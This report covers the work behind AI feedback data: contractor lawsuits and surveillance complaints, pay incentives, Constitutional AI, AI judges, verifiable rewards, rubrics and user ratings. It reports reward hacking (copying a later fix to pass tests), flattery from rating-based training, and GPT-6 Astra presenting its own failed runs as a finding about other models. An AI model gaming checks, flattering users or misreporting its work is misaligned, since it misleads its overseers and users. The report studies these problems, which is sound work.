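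Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the case, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked as Scale AI contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The sum is about 1.4% of Scale AI's 2024 revenue. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether these workers were employees.

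Similar disputes have continued. In May 2025, Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action against Surge AI. That month Chloe Agape, a former Scale AI worker in New York, also sued Scale AI, alleging that the company did not pay for time beyond a task's allotment. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of the company the day she sued.

A suit in Texas accuses Mercor of classifying more than 30,000 people as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June 2026, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private and usually deals with one worker at a time, so it could end the class action without a public ruling on whether the workers were misclassified.

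Other suits concern harm to workers rather than wages. In January 2025, six contractors filed a suit alleging that disturbing material on Outlier had caused them severe psychological harm (*Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure*). This is the closest parallel to the Sama case in work on chatbots, but the allegations remain unproven. Mercor faced at least seven class actions after the data breach of March 2026 (Bindley, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, 2026). According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs in at least four of them were contractors who had found work through Mercor.

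### The complaints about surveillance on Outlier

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each is on behalf of an individual Outlier worker. Rijo sets out three grievances:

- **Tracking:** noyb alleges that Outlier ran advertising and analytics tools while people worked, and passed information about them to companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
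- **Identity checks:** Workers had to submit repeatedly to face scans by an outside company, Persona.
- **Access to data:** Scale AI allegedly did not answer workers' requests for the information it held about them.

Noyb's five complaints against Scale AI describe up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that studies platform work, found that the recorded data was enough to reconstruct a video of a whole work session.

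Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale AI called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate the next day, and said that Outlier discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* does tell workers that the company may ask for their government identification and location, and that it collects information about their activity.

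Disclosure may not be enough, because under the GDPR consent is valid only if people give it freely. The regulators may have to consider whether someone could refuse the tracking and still get work. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

Vendors have a reason to monitor contractors. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that contractors install time-tracking software so the company can check that they are not cutting corners, and that it had caught some using AI to rate AI responses. But mouse movements are weak evidence of careful reading, and sending data to an advertising company does nothing to detect cheating. Zhang, Pang and colleagues proposed a scoring method for detecting copied chatbot answers that uses only annotators' choices,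 so a vendor could try it without recording anyone's screen.

### Flexible hours and local wages

The companies mainly argue that they offer flexible work at good pay, often to people with few alternatives. Part of this is clearly true. Even the union's report describes how workers value flexible and accessible work. One lawyer told the Wall Street Journal that she used Mercor to supplement her income. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who do specialist AI training work include some with full-time jobs, as well as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who cannot find a job.

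Flexible work most benefits people with another source of income, because they can ignore a task that arrives on a Sunday evening. Katya was saving for first and last months' rent on an apartment when her first project disappeared, so she could hardly turn down the next one. An annotator in her position has to be available whenever the vendor has work.

According to TIME, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour when Sama's staff were working for OpenAI. That is above the lower end of TIME's range for the workers' pay and slightly above the lower end of Sama's, although both ranges are after tax. Some workers earned more than that minimum, but these figures don't show a generous premium for reading accounts of abuse.

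In the United States, $15 an hour is more than twice the federal minimum wage of $7.25 but below California's 2025 minimum of $16.50. Contractors also pay the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, about $1 an hour at that rate, and unpaid waiting lowers their hourly earnings further. The specialist rates support the companies' case much better, at least for people who get enough hours.

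### Whether working conditions change the labels

There is good reason to expect poor conditions to produce poor labels. In the general budget for 100,000 comparisons, an annotator earned $1.67 for a five-minute judgement, or $20 an hour. If that rate per judgement is fixed, someone who skims both responses in two minutes earns $50 an hour, while someone who takes eight minutes to check the facts earns $12.50.

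Rejecting bad work does not easily correct this incentive. Suppose the vendor pays only when an annotator agrees with a reviewer. Careful annotators agree with each other about 73% of the time, so a careful person working at the five-minute pace would earn $14.60 an hour. Someone who guessed at random every two minutes would agree half the time and earn $25. Test questions with obvious answers would catch people who guess at random, but not those who skim.

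Payment per task also gives fast workers more influence over the data. If two people work the same hours, and one makes a judgement every two minutes while the other takes five, the faster one supplies 71% of their combined labels. Something similar happened with the Mechanical Turk workers in Anthropic's select group.

Experiments on simpler tasks only partly support the idea that better pay means better work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts randomly varied the pay for sorting images and solving word puzzles on Mechanical Turk. People did more tasks when the pay was higher, but they were no more accurate. In the word puzzles, however, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work at lower cost than paying for each word.

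Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for accuracy. The bonuses improved results only on tasks where extra effort led to better answers. Checking facts in two chatbot responses is probably such a task, but deciding which of two jokes is funnier probably isn't. However, a vendor has to know the right answer to pay a bonus for accuracy, and for many comparisons nobody knows it.

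The evidence on time limits is weaker. The union survey recorded what workers believed about their accuracy but did not measure it. Hosking and colleagues' annotators worked quickly and missed most errors, but the study had no comparison group with more time. Saunders and colleagues' annotators missed most of the planted flaws even without a time limit. Extra time may therefore help little on hard tasks unless annotators also get better tools or training.

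Insecurity could make labels better or worse. Annotators who expect a project to vanish have little reason to master long instructions, but those who fear losing access may work more carefully. They may also choose whatever they think the reviewer would choose, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate. Stress may lead annotators to favour comforting responses, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, but this too is untested. Sudden cancellations more clearly hurt the developer, who may have to train a new team when it returns with a new batch.

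A vendor could test many of these effects cheaply. It could randomly assign annotators to hourly pay or payment per task, give both groups the same responses with planted flaws, and count how many flaws each group found. If the true detection rates were 27% and 35%, about 520 judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, which might double the number needed. Even then, at the general budget's price of $2.50 per judgement, including the vendor's margin, the labels would cost about $5,000. The same design would work for testing time limits, or for comparing a guaranteed number of hours with work that can stop without notice.

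## Replacing human comparisons with AI judges, automatic checks and written criteria

Annotators are expensive and hard to schedule, and they often disagree, so developers have looked for ways to do without them. In AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons or gives the grades. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, and a rubric lets a model grade each response against written criteria. Developers can also learn from the assistant's existing users. All these methods reduce the work of comparing responses, but people still have to write the principles, tasks or criteria and check that the resulting assistant works well.

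### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmful responses. In their place the team wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles. One asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The starting point was an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, which would therefore help with almost anything. The procedure had six steps:

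1. The helpful assistant answers prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model generated another 140,335.
2. The assistant criticises its own response according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times for each prompt. In one example, the first response recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the revision advises against it as an invasion of privacy.
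3. Developers fine-tune a base model on the revisions, along with helpful responses to ordinary prompts.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the better one according to one of the principles.
5. Developers train a reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

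In the fourth step, the judge gives a probability for each answer, and the reward model learns from that probability instead of a win or loss. This worked well until the team let the judge reason before answering, which made it almost certain every time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 99% certainty corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. The team fixed this by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to 0.41.

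Crowd workers judged the new assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, whereas the earlier assistant had often just said "I can't answer that". But the test favoured the new method, because Anthropic told the crowd workers to prefer a response that engaged with the question over an equally harmless one that dodged it. The annotators behind the older labels had probably rewarded evasive answers, because Anthropic had asked them only about harm. Better instructions to human annotators might have achieved some of the same improvement, though rewriting a few principles is much quicker than collecting new labels.

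The policy could also exploit the AI labels. With too much training, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to harmful prompts. The method removed the annotators who judged harm, but people still made all the helpfulness comparisons, wrote many of the harmful prompts and compared the finished models more than 18,000 times.

### AI labels against human labels

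Constitutional AI changed both the instructions and the judge, so it could not show how AI labels compare with human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made this comparison at Google by having PaLM 2 relabel existing human datasets. PaLM 2 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the two results because the order could affect its choice. They trained one small policy with the AI labels and another with the human labels. The table shows how human evaluators judged the two policies. The first four rows give the percentage of cases in which they preferred the policy to the fine-tuned model it started from.

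| Test | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful replies, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When the evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, so neither had a clear advantage.

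This is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences. On new pairs of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted 79.3% of people's choices, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 74.2%. For helpful replies, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. A simpler labelling prompt for summaries produced a more accurate reward model (77.9%), but people preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time. A reward model's accuracy on held-out human choices is therefore a poor way to decide between two AI judges. The developer has to train a policy with each judge and ask people to compare the results.

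An AI label cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one. The AI figure covers reading an 830-token prompt twice at GPT-4's 2023 price, and the human figure is Google Cloud's annotation rate for reading 304 words. Neither includes the cost of preparing instructions or checking the labels. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost $6,000 from the model and $67,000 from people. Both kinds of label cost more for chatbot responses, which are often longer than summaries of Reddit posts. At the general budget's price of $2.50 for a five-minute judgement, the human labels would cost $250,000.

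Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. The AI judge scored each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained with a reward model and a judge of the same size. Leaving out the reward model means it can't become outdated as the policy changes, but the developer has to run the judge on every response the policy generates during training.

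### Combining people and AI judges

Adding AI labels to human ones does not necessarily help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when it was trained on human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. They suggested using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved model's responses.

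A developer can also correct the AI judge's bias with a small number of human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites work from the same year that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and gives mathematical guarantees for recovering people's preferences.

Adding a large number of AI labels to a small set of human labels saves surprisingly little human labelling unless the judge is already good. Suppose a judge compares 100,000 pairs and picks the longer response 62% of the time. People then judge 1,000 of those pairs and pick the longer response 55% of the time, so the judge overrates length by about seven points. If the judge and the people agree on 75% of pairs, a standard formula from survey statistics shows that adding the AI labels makes the estimate of how often people prefer the longer response as precise as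 about 1,300 human labels would. If they agree on 90%, it is as precise as about 2,800 would make it.

Another option is to send people only the hard cases. The judge could compare every pair in both orders and send people those where its verdict changes. If that happened for 20% of 100,000 pairs, the human labels would cost $50,000 instead of $250,000. But many of these pairs would probably be hard because the responses are about equally good, and people disagree most on such pairs too. A polished but wrong answer could also win in both orders, and then no person would see it. The developer therefore needs people to label a random sample of the pairs where the verdict stays the same.

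### How well AI judges do on difficult work

PaLM 2 agreed with human annotators 78% of the time on which of two Reddit summaries was better, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident. More recent models do much worse on a harder kind of judgement.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time,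 and the worst about 41%. Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points because there are only 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

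A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and apparently could not search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures whether models agree with experts, not whether the experts were right. It also covers only one field and gives little evidence of how well models judge everyday requests.

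Epoch AI's tests cover a wider range of professional work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reported an earlier round, found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that needed judgement. Neither round tested how well models judge such work, but a developer who used one of them to judge research or design would risk training the policy to repeat the judge's weaknesses.

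### Self-preference

An AI judge that favours its own writing would teach a policy to write like the judge. It is hard to establish whether judges do this, since a model may rank its own answer first because that answer is better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer. Each of the models tested ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Judges favoured other models from their own family by about the same amount. The usual precautions did little. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers without the rubric, and hiding which model had written each answer made almost no difference.

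However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that some of these results reflect a judge's inability to solve the problem rather than a preference for its own answers. A model that cannot solve a maths problem tends to accept the same wrong answer it would have given. The paper therefore compares how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats those of a similarly capable model. This removed nearly 99% of the apparent self-preference on a set of maths problems, but on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still clearly favoured themselves.

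AI judges can also be biased against their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. Developers therefore have to test each judge on the task they will use it for. Using judges from several model families should reduce the problem, but it won't remove biases they all share, such as favouring long answers.

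### Verifiable rewards

In maths and programming, developers can often do without judges. A program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against its tests. The check costs almost nothing and applies the same standard to every response, even one that no person could have written.

The policy tries each task many times and learns from the differences between its attempts. In a common version of the method, the amount by which training reinforces attempt $i$ depends on its reward minus the average for that task:

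$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If two of eight attempts pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each success 0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every result is zero after the subtraction and the policy learns nothing.

Tasks therefore have to be difficult but not impossible. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI developers and the companies that sell them training tasks, and several said they wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success.

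People still have to create these tasks, which takes skill. Someone has to write a prompt and a reliable check, and sometimes a second person has to solve the task without seeing the answer to prove that it is possible. According to Barber and Denain, a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. That is far more than a comparison costs, but a developer can reuse the task. If the model tries a $1,000 task 64 times, each scored attempt costs about $16, and less if the task is used again. Developers also use the method beyond maths and code. They now buy imitation websites and spreadsheet programs where a model might have to find the cheapest apartment or build a table of revenue by region. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

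The people interviewed worried most about reward hacking, where the model passes the check without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might search the project's later history and copy the real fix. If 4% of attempts solve a task properly and 1% pass by cheating, training rewards both equally, and a fifth of the attempts it reinforces are cheats. A trick that works on many tasks may spread faster than the skills needed to solve each one. Preventing reward hacking takes many rounds of testing, and one founder described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks.

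A check also rewards only what it measures. A clear explanation and a confused one get the same reward if they end with the same number. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass a program's tests, although some are much better designed. Correct personal advice may still be tactless, and often there is nothing to check, because nobody can say in advance whether a user should leave a job.

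Current models show that a very capable assistant is not always pleasant to use. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the statement and argues that the strongest version solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants.

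### Rubrics

Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can check the answer. An expert lists what a good response should contain, and an AI judge decides whether each response meets each criterion. The judge therefore answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one.

For example, a user who takes a common type of blood pressure medicine, an ACE inhibitor, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A pharmacist might write the rubric below, and an AI judge would fill in the last two columns:

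| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the medicine | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about the risk to the kidneys | 4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol as a usually safer choice | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says when to ask a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | Yes | No |
| Claims the combination is always safe | −6 | No | No |

The score is the sum of the points earned divided by the highest possible total:

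$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for a criterion and $c_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Response A scores 10/14, or 0.71, and response B scores 9/14, or 0.64. The policy then trains on these scores as it would on a reward model's.

The pharmacist has to decide in advance how much each quality matters, but never compares two responses. If the kidney warning were worth 6 points instead of 4, response B would win by 0.69 to 0.63. Annotators make the same kind of trade-off each time they compare responses, usually without recording it. A rubric records the weights, so other experts can dispute them and the developer can change them without collecting new labels.

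Writing a rubric can also be cheaper than collecting comparisons. In the specialist budget for 100,000 comparisons, one 15-minute judgement cost $37.50, including the vendor's margin. An hour spent writing a rubric would cost $150 on the same terms, as much as four judgements, and the rubric can be used to score thousands of responses, including those of later models. However, each rubric applies to only one prompt or one type of prompt, so a developer covering 10,000 different questions would have to pay for many rubrics or have a model draft them.

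Some evidence suggests that written criteria improve both judges and reward models. In the TASTE experiments, giving models the researchers' rubric raised Fable 5's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, though GPT-5.6 Sol improved by only two points. Srivastava and colleagues trained the more accurate reward model on pairs built around a written list of criteria, but did not use that model for reinforcement learning.

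Rubrics work best where experts can say what they want, which the business experts studied by Lin, Hirota and colleagues often could not do. A policy can also exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. For example, a long, cold reply that lists every warning would get full marks on the pharmacist's rubric, because none of the criteria mentions length or tone.

Rubrics that give partial credit can also reward unusable work. Hong and colleagues used a rubric to grade models' work on Epoch AI's tasks. The two best models met 65% of its items, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the output limit in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have earned much of their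 score on the easier items. In training, a policy could raise its reward by meeting such items without ever producing usable work, unless the rubric gives no credit to responses with a serious fault.

### Feedback from ordinary use

An assistant's users also judge its responses. Some click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and some choose between two responses. Others reveal an opinion through what they do next, such as asking for another answer, correcting the code or giving up. This feedback is cheap to collect and covers real requests and the current model's responses. Companies with their own products can also use the requests themselves. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a programming assistant and can turn its users' data into training tasks.

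User ratings can mislead because most people don't rate most responses, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 10,000 people see each of two versions of an assistant. The first satisfies 90% of them, and 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. That produces 90 positive ratings and 50 negative ones, so 64% are positive. The second version satisfies only 85% but is so charming that 2% of its satisfied users leave a rating, while the rate among dissatisfied users is still 5%. It gets 170 positive ratings and 75 negative ones, or 69% positive, so the developer would conclude that the worse version was better.

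Ratings also leave out people who have stopped using the assistant or never started, as well as those who receive an email it wrote or live with the results of its advice. Rewarding such ratings directly can make a model flatter its users, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for this reason. Choices between two responses have a similar weakness. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on votes from Chatbot Arena, its wrong answers became more convincing.

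Users' other behaviour is no easier to interpret than their clicks. A programmer may rewrite the assistant's code because it was wrong or because the plan changed, and a user who ends a conversation may be satisfied or frustrated. User feedback is most useful for finding problems. Paid annotators with enough time can then examine a sample of the responses that users liked or disliked to find out why.

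### What developers combine today

Published training recipes show a clear move away from new human comparisons:

| Recipe | Human comparisons | AI judgements | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | All comparisons | None | None |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | None |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | None for its preference pairs | Part of reinforcement learning | Part of reinforcement learning |
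| Rufus-Air (2026) | None in its RLHF stage | RLHF stage | Most of the other reinforcement learning |

Olmo 3's preference pairs, each with one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, didn't even need an AI judge.

These recipes still depend indirectly on human preferences. An AI judge trained with RLHF reproduces some of what earlier annotators liked, including their mistakes, and so does a strong model whose responses serve as the preferred half of each pair. Open developers can skip collecting new human comparisons partly because other companies have already paid for earlier ones. Some organisations still collect new comparisons, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3.

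The leading companies disclose much less about their current mix. Even their suppliers often don't know it. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use his company's tasks for reinforcement learning and how much for producing examples to imitate. OpenAI publicly described its reward based on thumbs-up ratings only after the GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

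This secrecy makes a model's faults hard to explain. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when that is not what the user asked for. This is one commentator's impression, and outsiders can't test it without knowing how much of the model's training reward came from AI judges, how much from automatic checks and how much from people.
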